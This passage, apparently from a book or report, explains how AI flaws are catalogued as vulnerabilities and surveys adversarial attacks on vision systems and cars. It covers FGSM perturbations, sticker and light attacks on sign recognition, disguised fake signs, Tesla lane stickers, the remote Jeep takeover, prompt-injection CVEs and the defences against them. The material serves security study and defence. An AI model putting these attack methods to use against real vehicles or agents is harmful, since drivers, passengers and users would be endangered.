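Spring and colleagues also checked the note, VU#425163, against the CVE assignment rules of the time and found that, read literally, the rules entitled it to an identifier. No vendor could confirm the flaw, because nobody owns gradient descent, but the note met the other requirements. The rules called for one identifier for the method instead of one for each product, because nobody knew a secure way to train a network by gradient descent.

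Several of CERT/CC's analysts disagreed. They saw it as a weakness, a general type of flaw that belongs in a separate list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). For example, "buffer overflow" is a CWE entry, while the overflow in one version of TensorFlow is a CVE entry. They objected that the algorithm had no owner, that many networks never receive input from an attacker, and that organisations with deadlines for fixing listed vulnerabilities would have no fix to install. The paper leaves the question open. The analysts' argument seems stronger, since an identifier is most useful when people can use it to find out which product is affected.

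A second version of the experiment gives identifiers to individual trained models. The example, "CVE-tee", is a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two publicly available person detectors. Because a model is a file with a version, the advice can be specific, such as using infrared cameras because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. The drawback is that every trained model of the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every release would have open entries from the start, most of them rated critical. Spring and colleagues still expected no more than several hundred entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers of all kinds in 2019.

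Apple may already have set a precedent for treating a model's error as a vulnerability and a better model as the fix. It resolved CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID login, by improving the machine-learning models, but it has released no details.

### What companies accept

Companies that receive reports have to decide whether an error in a learned system counts as a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied how 264 AI vendors handle this. They took the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories and looked for each company's disclosure policy, which explains how to report a flaw, or its bug bounty, which pays for reports. They found policies for 168 companies. The other 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, and only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws.

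The researchers then counted which problems the policies accept. A few of the results:

| Problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) | 3 | 8 |
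| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the distinction between a policy and a specification. Companies readily accept a problem when it breaks a rule they can name, such as one about who may see which data, but hesitate when the complaint is about the content of an answer.

They gave different kinds of reasons for refusing. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the behaviour was expected, both of which are claims that no policy was violated. Five said the problems could not be reproduced, which is a complaint about evidence. Two said they could not patch the problem, which may be a good reason not to pay for reports of it but does not show that it is harmless.

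A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in a "silent" group, and one of them, the coding-tool maker Cursor, had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Only seven vendors rejected reports of AI flaws outright. Among the 33 bounty programmes with public prices for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most others and four paid less.

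### How the catalogues handle AI in 2026

The current CVE rules, in force since August 2024, forbid assigners to decide whether a problem gets an identifier based on the type of technology alone, and they name AI as an example. Assigners therefore cannot refuse an identifier only because the problem is in a model. If they remain unsure after a reasonable effort, they should assign one.

In practice the entries mostly concern software around models. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record its AI working group's view that most issues arise in applications of AI models and not in the models. Two entries are typical:

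- A flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private discussion. The record, in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, lists the affected versions.
- A flaw in an Amazon toolkit for building agents let a crafted prompt run code without the human approval that the toolkit was supposed to require. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* has the record, from August 2026, which tells users to upgrade to version 0.8.5.

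Both look like any other CVE entry. They have a product, version numbers and a rule that everyone recognises, and readers can see what went wrong without a theory of what makes a chatbot's answer correct.

The list of weaknesses, run by the non-profit MITRE, can include more general problems. In April 2026 MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* listed 17 entries, of which 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often occur in AI products. The four specific to AI are poor handling of adversarial inputs, failure to check a generative model's output, prompts that let a model confuse users' text with the developer's instructions, and settings that make a model err too often. The first is close to what CERT/CC's analysts wanted for VU#425163. MITRE admits that it still has difficulty separating attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them. In October it released version 5.0 of the list,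 which can record the stage of an AI system's development at which a weakness enters, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get a CVE. Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property? And is the problem unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users fix it? NVIDIA's answer is almost always no. It argues that when an attacker extracts data from a database through a badly written website, the flaw is in the website, and that when an application exposes a model to hostile queries, the flaw is likewise in the application. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned so that it misbehaves when triggered.

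The second question is sensible, for the reason the CERT/CC analysts had. The first is less convincing. NVIDIA holds that a fooled model is still working as designed, but a sign reader is meant to read signs, not merely to apply its parameters. NVIDIA also relies only on the narrower half of the CVE definition and omits the half about implicit policies. And the CVE Program wants vulnerabilities to have identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

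Companies have some freedom to decide which errors count as vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with model behaviour from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through separate channels. It generally assigns CVE identifiers only for software it distributes, not for problems on its own servers, presumably because users would have no fix to install. A serious flaw in a hosted chatbot may therefore never appear in the CVE catalogue, and counts of CVE entries will understate the number of such flaws.

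### What a report has to prove

The evidence for a conventional flaw can be very simple. If version 3.2 of a program has a known hole and a server runs version 3.2, the server is vulnerable unless something else protects it. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes how the evidence changes across the layers of an AI product. For the underlying servers, a version match is enough. For the tools that an agent uses, someone has to read the code and trace the data through it. For the agent's own behaviour, a tester has to interact with the agent. For the model, the finding is the rate at which it misbehaves under different kinds of attack.

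Rates cause trouble for the usual test, which is whether the company can reproduce the problem. If an attack works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack works 2% of the time, a company that tries it ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work, so the company will probably close the report as unreproducible. An attacker who automates 200 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Low success rates also make a fix hard to confirm. An attack that still works 3% of the time after retraining has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

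A single screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving proves little, and so does a company's failure to reproduce the behavior. A useful report gives the exact version and settings, the number of attempts and successes, who could supply the input, and which rule the result breaks. The last two details are easy to forget, and they matter more as the number of reports grows. At the CVE Program's (2026) July forum on AI tools that find flaws, participants stressed that more vulnerabilities do not automatically mean more risk.

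### Five cases

When a car misreads a sign in fog, the error may be a dangerous safety defect, but it is not a vulnerability, because nobody caused it deliberately. It would be a vulnerability if someone could cause it at will, for instance with a fog machine at the junction.

If stickers on a stop sign make a car misread it, the car has a vulnerability, because a stranger can decide where it stops. The vulnerability belongs to the car more than to the network that reads the sign. If the car also checks a map that shows the stop sign, it can stop even when the network makes the same error, and the stickers no longer give a stranger that control. It is less clear whether the flaw would get a CVE identifier. The CVE Program tells assigners not to count physical attacks unless the product has a security feature, supported claim or policy against them. But its examples involve theft, damage and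 access to a device's chips, and the person with the stickers never touches the car, so this exclusion may not apply.

If a user talks a chatbot into an insult that the user asked for and nobody else sees, this is hardly a security matter. According to Piao and colleagues, Google rejects jailbreak reports for a similar reason, that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. Still, the chatbot has broken its developer's content rules, and MITRE's entry on unchecked output mentions content policy beside security policy, which leaves some room to treat the insult as a security matter. The case for doing so is much clearer if an outsider plants text that makes a shop's chatbot insult customers, because the outsider then controls what the shop tells them. The consequences depend on what the model can reach. The entry on prompt injection, as copied in CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1427*, lists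 consequences ranging from racial slurs to an attacker running code, which can happen if the output feeds a program that executes it.

A memory bug in an image library that skews a model is an error, a bug and a vulnerability at once. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues looked for such bugs with fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of mutated inputs until it crashes. Since a wrong answer doesn't crash anything, they added code that forced a crash whenever OpenCV, a popular vision library, failed to find a face in a photo that plainly had one. After 10.1 million mutations, they had a picture that Google Photos displayed properly but OpenCV garbled, so the face went undetected. The attack did not depend on the trained model.

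The researchers found seven bugs in four pieces of software and could exploit six. The most striking was in Malheur, a program that groups malicious software into families. A corrupted archive could overwrite the table of measurements in Malheur's memory, including those for files the attacker had not submitted, which an adversarial example cannot do. The researchers had to switch off a standard memory protection to demonstrate this. Programmers fixed the bug in the ordinary way, by making Malheur reject such archives. It was less clear who should fix some of the others, because a learning program inherits the bugs of every library it uses. The work led to three CVE identifiers, all for memory-corruption bugs. The picture-garbling bug got none, although it was also a coding mistake that an attacker could use.

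Even a rare error can count as a vulnerability if an attacker can trigger it deliberately. Suppose a tester runs ten million pictures through a warehouse alarm and discovers that it misses people who carry a certain striped umbrella. The rarity is reassuring for safety but hardly matters for security, because a burglar can buy the umbrella. If the alarm missed people only when lightning struck behind them, the mistake would be just an error, because no burglar could arrange that. The warehouse owner would probably call the umbrella mistake a vulnerability, but it might not qualify for a CVE identifier. The CVE rules advise against listing ways to evade detection unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect the specific pattern it missed.

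## Perception: attacks through what a system sees

A burglar who can fool a warehouse alarm by carrying the right umbrella doesn't need a password or access to the alarm's software, because the camera films anyone who walks in front of it. Conventional programs also take input from strangers, but programmers can often protect them by checking the input first. A web form, for example, can reject a birth date that contains letters. This kind of check can't catch a stop sign with stickers on it, because a photo of the sign is still a valid photo. The system has to interpret the photo to determine what it shows, and the attacker interferes with that interpretation.

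Attackers can use tools as cheap as paper, tape or a mirror. Researchers have steered a car by placing stickers on the road and have put written commands on signs for systems that can read, but they have mostly studied attacks on ordinary road signs.

### A small change that raises the loss

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the usual mathematical definition of the attack. Let x be a picture, written as a list of pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let y be its correct label. Let f be the trained network and L the loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

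max L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the loss, while the attacker leaves the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. The attack succeeds if the network's top answer is no longer correct.

The number ε limits how much any pixel's value may change. A common choice is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a cow, and a different answer from the network would be correct. The limit also makes up for the missing specification, since people can agree that a stop sign is still a stop sign after each pixel has changed by up to 3%.

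### Ten thousand tiny changes

A simple classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it takes in 10,000 pixels, multiplies each one by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An attacker can change each pixel's value by 0.01.

The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0.

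Now suppose someone moves each pixel by the same amount but picks each direction by tossing a coin. Most of the changes cancel out. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (the standard deviation) is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved.

If the original picture scored 0.5, the logistic formula gives a 62% probability of a stop sign. The attacker's change lowers the score to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so the answer flips. Random changes nearly always leave the score between 0.47 and 0.53. A tester would need a random change with 50 times the typical effect to flip the answer, which would practically never happen however long the tests ran.

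Larger pictures make the gap wider. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that the attacker's effect is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels. This effect grows in proportion to n, while the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of n. With a million pixels, the attacker's change would have 1,000 times the effect of a typical random one.

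This makes testing harder. Fuzzing, which tests software with partly random inputs, works well in conventional security and found the bug that made OpenCV garble a photo. Random tests can find a flaw if enough inputs trigger it. In the example above, though, a developer could try ten million noisy pictures without seeing a mistake and still release a classifier that an attacker can fool with a single calculation.

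Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. In place of the weights, the attacker uses the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel:

δ = ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

On pictures of handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, this one step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily. The researchers then trained similar networks on digits with random noise of the same size, but this hardly helped. The error rates were 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the direction after each.

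Newer driving software shows the same difference between chosen and random changes. In *Off the Rails* (2026), researchers attacked four learned driving planners with a patch optimised to cause collisions. On one recorded drive, the patch succeeded against all four, while a patch with a random texture did no systematic harm. That result comes from a single drive, though, and over a larger set the optimised patch had little effect on one of the planners.

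All of these calculations require the network's parameters, which carmakers do not publish. An outsider can instead try a transfer attack, which means building the attack against a similar public network, called a surrogate, and hoping that it also fools the real target. This is often worth trying because networks with different designs and training data often misclassify the same altered pictures, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted.

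### Disagreement about the cause

Researchers still disagree about why networks have this weakness. The linear example suggests that the large number of pixels causes it. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues against this using images of only two pixels each. Many lines can separate two groups of points perfectly, but some run so close to the points that a small change moves a point across. The paper therefore blames a badly placed boundary, whatever the number of pixels. The cause matters for defence because better training might move the boundary, while removing pixels would take away detail that a camera needs to capture.

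*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the first view. In its experiments, attacks became consistently easier as the pictures got larger, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the geometry of large pictures or the design of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer another explanation. They generated small colour pictures, each made of 3,072 numbers, that a network labelled "cat" with more than 90% confidence, and found that these pictures varied in about 3,060 independent directions. Real photos of a single class vary in only 10 to 20, depending on the measure. The pictures the network labels "cat" therefore fill almost the whole space of possible pictures, including many that people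 would call noise, so any photo of a dog lies close to a picture the network would label "cat". Across 18 networks, narrower categories correlated with better resistance to attacks, but even the most robust networks had categories far broader than people's.

### From image files to road signs

Someone who attacks a real sign can't set the camera's pixel values directly, because a printer alters the colours and the car's camera films the sign from changing distances and angles, in changing light. A limit of 3% per pixel also makes little sense here, because a sticker changes a small area a lot. Attackers therefore use any colour but change only the area the sticker covers.

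To make a sticker work from many viewpoints, they use a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of raising the loss on one picture, they raise the average loss over many simulated views:

max E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)]

Here t is a randomly chosen combination of distance, angle and lighting, and E is the average over those choices. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a short history of the results. Brown and colleagues found that printed patterns could reliably fool image classifiers in the real world, and Eykholt and colleagues then fooled sign recognition with simple stickers.

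Attackers can also use light to make a system misread a road sign, which leaves nothing on the sign for a road crew to find. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Another attack, GhostStripe, misleads sign recognition with an effect that people can't see.

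These attacks got a lot of press coverage, but there was little evidence about how they affected real cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six attacks from 2017 to 2024 that hid or faked signs with printed patches or posters. Researchers had tried only two of the six on a commercial car, each on a single car model.

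### Thirty tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, borrowed or rented four recent cars. They did not say which four, but they listed five candidates: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers concentrated on hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from detecting a sign. They chose the three published attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar networks in the physical world: RP₂, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original teams. On the original test networks, the rebuilt RP₂ and FTE performed about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB did considerably better.

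The researchers built each attack against two public networks, which gave six patterns for stop signs and six for 25 mph signs. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. That made five pairs of car and sign, each tested with six patterns, for 30 combinations. They put each sign on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards it from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

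In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. It worked all three times in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks (18.9% for RP₂, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE). FTE's inventors had reported success against a commercial car, but FTE failed against all four commercial cars tested here.

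The two averages measure slightly different things. Earlier researchers generally counted the video frames in which a network missed the sign, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past it. Three drives are also too few to rule out an attack that works some of the time, since an attack with a 30% chance of success would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The researchers' estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 looks too high, because they included every car sold by all five candidate brands but tested only one model from each of four.

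Even so, 84 failures in those 28 combinations are good evidence that a sticker from a published paper will not fool most cars. The two successes are still worrying, because an attacker who owns the same model as the victim can try patterns until one works. One success came from RP₂, which worked every time in that combination despite having the worst record on unfamiliar networks.

### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

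Wang and colleagues think memory is part of the explanation. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars treated the sign as still being there until they had passed its position.

Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign on its way past, and an attack succeeds with probability p at each one. To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. To make the car register a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. The probabilities are:

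- hiding a sign: pⁿ
- faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sign is typically in view for at least two to five seconds, and the cars needed a second at most to memorise it, so n is at least two to five. With n = 5:

| Success at each chance | Hiding succeeds | Faking succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

The formulas assume that the chances are independent, which Wang and colleagues leave implicit. They probably aren't independent, because a sticker that fools the network at 20 metres will tend to fool it at 19 metres too, since the sign and the light are the same. If the outcomes always matched, hiding and faking would both succeed with probability p. The outcomes are probably only partly correlated, so faking should still be easier, but by less than in the table.

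The researchers also applied a version of the formulas to outdoor measurements at different distances. When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, RP₂ hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its calculated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%. For SIB's hiding attack, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. The fake-sign version of SIB had a calculated success rate of 87.6%, even though it fooled the network in far fewer frames than the hiding version.

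Memory can't be the whole explanation for the failures in the car tests, as the results for each car show:

| Car and sign | Remembers signs? | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Attacks fooled only one of the four cars, and it had the memory. The other two cars with the memory resisted every attack, as did the one without it, so other differences between the cars' systems must matter as well. Four cars are too few to conclude much about the memory's effect.

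Other parts of a car can also keep a recognition mistake from affecting how it drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier tests in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time and still had no effect on the complete system, which also included tracking, planning and control. According to *AdROD* (2026), a paper about a defence for object detectors, a car probably has to miss a stop sign over many frames before it breaks a traffic rule.

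### Fake signs disguised as advertisements

If the reasoning about memory is right, fake signs should work well on commercial cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to design pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a network misidentifies as a road sign. Someone could print such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

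The researchers drove two cars from leading brands past the pictures, ten times for each arrangement, while a person in the back seat watched the display. The cars showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. In a separate simulation with fake stop signs, the attack caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Older fake-sign attacks caused none because they fooled the network only at close range, too late to affect the car.

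This result fits the prediction but isn't a clean test of it. The pictures were better designed than earlier ones, the researchers tested only two cars on a sunny afternoon, and two members of the team had also worked on the earlier study.

An attacker could instead put up a forged 5 km/h sign, which would fool both drivers and cars, but more people would notice and report it than a disguised one. When the researchers asked 121 people whether an image contained a real sign, 21% said yes for the disguised signs and 90% for genuine ones. The disguise is far from perfect, since only 41% thought the disguised pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

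### Training against attacks

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, the training on altered examples that CERT/CC recommended. As a formula, it is:

min over θ of E[max L(f(x + δ), y)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner part is the attacker's problem from before. The outer part is ordinary training, where θ stands for the parameters and E for the average over the training pictures. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, training this way cut the error rate on attacked pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. But they measured this with the same one-step attack they had trained against. When the network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

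To compare defences, researchers use robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the network gets right under every allowed change. Because they can't try every change, they run several strong attacks and count the pictures the network still gets right, so the published figure is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, standardises this with a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Its organisers started it because it was still unclear which defences worked, despite thousands of papers on the subject.

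Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard's 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The most robust models for two standard collections of pictures scored as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 (small pictures, ten classes) | ImageNet (photos, a thousand classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest allowed change per pixel | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Best ordinary model, normal pictures | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Most robust model, normal pictures | 93.6% | 78.8% |
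| Most robust model, attacked pictures | 75.3% | 62.1% |

Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but 0% of attacked ones. A system that an attacker can still fool on a quarter of very simple pictures is real progress by comparison, but it is not secure in the way people expect a patched program to be.

The defence also makes models less accurate on normal photos. The most robust ImageNet model gets about 21% of them wrong, against 9% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but robust ImageNet models are still 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same design. A carmaker that used such a model would accept more everyday mistakes, which are a safety problem, in exchange for protection against attackers it may never meet. The newest model on the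 leaderboard dates from 2024, so these scores may not reflect the best current methods.

Larger models and more training improve robustness only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and reached 73.71% robustness on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. They predicted that robustness would level off at around 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, which they estimated would keep 25,000 advanced chips busy for 3,000 years.

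### Guarantees within a radius

Unlike adversarial training, a method called randomised smoothing comes with a proof. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the network answers "stop sign" on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change smaller than

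R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the final answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Researchers call R the certified radius.

If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still mostly overlaps the old one, and the proof uses this overlap to limit how much the vote can change. In the worst case, a change of size r lowers the share of correct votes from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The guarantee comes from the vote, so it holds even though random noise is a poor way to search for attacks.

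The guarantee covers only small changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, so the size of that change is √3, or about 1.73. The guarantee therefore does not cover even one fully changed pixel, let alone a sticker. More noise gives a larger radius, but only if the network still recognises the sign through it. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and each picture takes many runs of the network.

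Other defences target stickers directly. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck two paper bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions with the new defence did so in 12. The result is encouraging, but all the photos show one sign from less than five metres away, and the researchers had designed the bars to fool other networks. They left testing against attackers who know the defence for later work, and such attackers have broken many earlier defences.

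Because the car keeps a sign in memory once it has detected it, a defence against a hiding attack has to work only once as the car approaches, while a defence against a fake sign has to work every time.

### Do the same pictures fool people?

People sometimes misclassify attacked pictures too. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures on which their best network failed under attack. Assuming those people would have classified all the other pictures correctly, their average score on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. In 727 of the pictures, the attack had apparently destroyed the original object or drawn a different one, such as a convincing picture of the wrong animal, so the network is hardly at fault for giving the "wrong" answer. Without those pictures, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49%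 and the human estimate to 96.46%, so most of the gap remains. The human figures are rough because all three people belonged to the research team.

Those pictures came from an attack on a very robust network. Attacks on such networks have to change what a picture shows, because subtler changes no longer work. Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like faint noise, and it is less clear whether they affect people at all.

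*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) describes experiments in which people saw altered pictures under time pressure. In one test, they had to choose between two wrong labels, and they chose the attack's target more often. If the alterations had only made the pictures harder to see, people would have had no reason to prefer that label.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two nearly identical versions of the same photo and asked, for instance, which was more like a cat, even when the photo showed something else. An attack had altered one version to make a neural network more likely to label it a cat. In three experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people were slightly more likely than chance to choose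 the version that the network's response predicted. The 95% confidence intervals for the average bias lay between 0.03 and 0.07, where zero would mean pure guessing. The effect appears to be real but small, and mistaking a truck for a cat is very different from having to choose which of two photos of a truck looks more like one.

Researchers have disagreed about whether people can guess what a network will answer when shown an image made to fool it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could do so reliably for many kinds of these images, including patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* suggests that much of this was educated guessing from superficial features such as colour, made easier by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement between people and networks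 fell almost to chance.

For a road sign, the differences between how people and networks recognise it are more useful to an attacker than the similarities. Ma and colleagues generated stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to both. Without the word "STOP", only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign, but networks still detected one 82% of the time. Networks detected one 62% of the time without the usual shape and 69% without the usual colour. An attacker can therefore leave out the word but keep the shape and colour, so that a car registers a stop sign where most drivers see none.

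## Driving: what changes when no person is at the wheel

If a car brakes for a fake stop sign that only its software recognises, a driver can press the accelerator and carry on. A robotaxi has no driver to do this. Attackers can also make a car do the wrong thing without fooling its camera, and two questions help to sort these other attacks. The first is whether the attacker breached a digital system, which means getting into a computer or network without permission. The second is whether the attacker deceived a learned function, which means giving it something that it misinterprets.

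### Taking over a Jeep through its radio

In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a reporter drove it on a highway, according to Fortune (2015). *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains how they did it.

The Jeep's radio had a mobile phone connection and an open port, a numbered channel on which a program accepts messages. The researchers used that port to run their own commands on the radio. The radio could not directly reach the internal network that links the steering, brakes and engine, so the researchers replaced the software on a second chip that could. They could then send messages that the car's other computers accepted as genuine.

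Some of the Jeep's protections limited what the researchers could do. The car ignored certain messages above about 5 to 10 mph, so they could disable the brakes or turn the wheel only at low speed. Its parking system also switched itself off if it received contradictory messages, so the researchers had to stop one of the car's computers from sending the real messages before they could steer.

This was a breach, and it involved deception only in the loose sense that the steering computer accepted forged messages. The computer followed a rule that people had written, which was to turn the wheel when it received a correctly formed command. The flaw was that strangers could send such commands. Automation still played a part, because a car's steering accepts commands from the network only to support features like automatic parking and lane keeping.

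The remedy was also conventional. Chrysler released a patch, the mobile network blocked the port, and the company recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Owners could install the patch from a USB drive or go to a dealer. The US road safety regulator's file on the recall, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), records the researchers' demonstration but no complaints, crashes or injuries. Chrysler had fixed 80% of the vehicles after a year and 98.6% after two, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

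CERT/CC also published an ordinary vulnerability note on the flaw, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). It names a manufacturer and a product, unlike the later note about networks trained by gradient descent.

### Steering a Tesla with stickers

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a way to send a Tesla Model S into the wrong lane without breaking into any of its computers.

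The researchers first tried to hide a lane marking from the car. Small changes to the line had almost no effect, and the patches that did hide it were conspicuous enough that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lines, so it could detect a lane from little evidence.

A network that does this well might also find lanes that don't exist, so they tried faking one. They put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction. The self-steering car treated them as a continuation of the right-hand edge of its lane and drove across the junction into the oncoming lane. As with road signs, faking something proved easier than hiding it, though here the likely reason was the training data rather than the car's memory.

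The lab broke into its own Tesla to study the software, but the stickers mislead the software even in a car that nobody has broken into.

Tesla could make its software reject any lane that leads into oncoming traffic, and the lab recommended something similar. That would stop this trick but not the general method. According to CERT/CC's note on gradient descent, researchers had produced similar effects by January 2020 with projected images, for instance from drones.

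People also disagreed about whether the stickers were a security problem. Experts told the trade publication FreightWaves, for *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, that the stickers fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles. Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response, which was that the stickers were not a real-world concern because "a driver can easily override Autopilot at any time".

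Carmakers had answered earlier research in a similar way. When Valasek and Miller showed in 2013 that they could control cars through a cable, Toyota replied that it focused on stopping wireless attacks from outside the vehicle. The Jeep attack two years later was wireless. Tesla's answer was reasonable for a car with an attentive driver, but it does not apply to a robotaxi.

### Fifty robotaxis in a dead-end street

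One evening in July 2025, 50 people gathered at what they called San Francisco's longest dead-end street and each ordered a Waymo at the same time. The cars came, nobody got in, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, according to SFist (2025). The company eventually disabled rides within two blocks until the morning. The organiser, software engineer Riley Walz, made the prank public that October and called it the first "Waymo DDOS", as Bedigan (2025) reported in the Independent. In a DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack, many machines overwhelm one service with requests.

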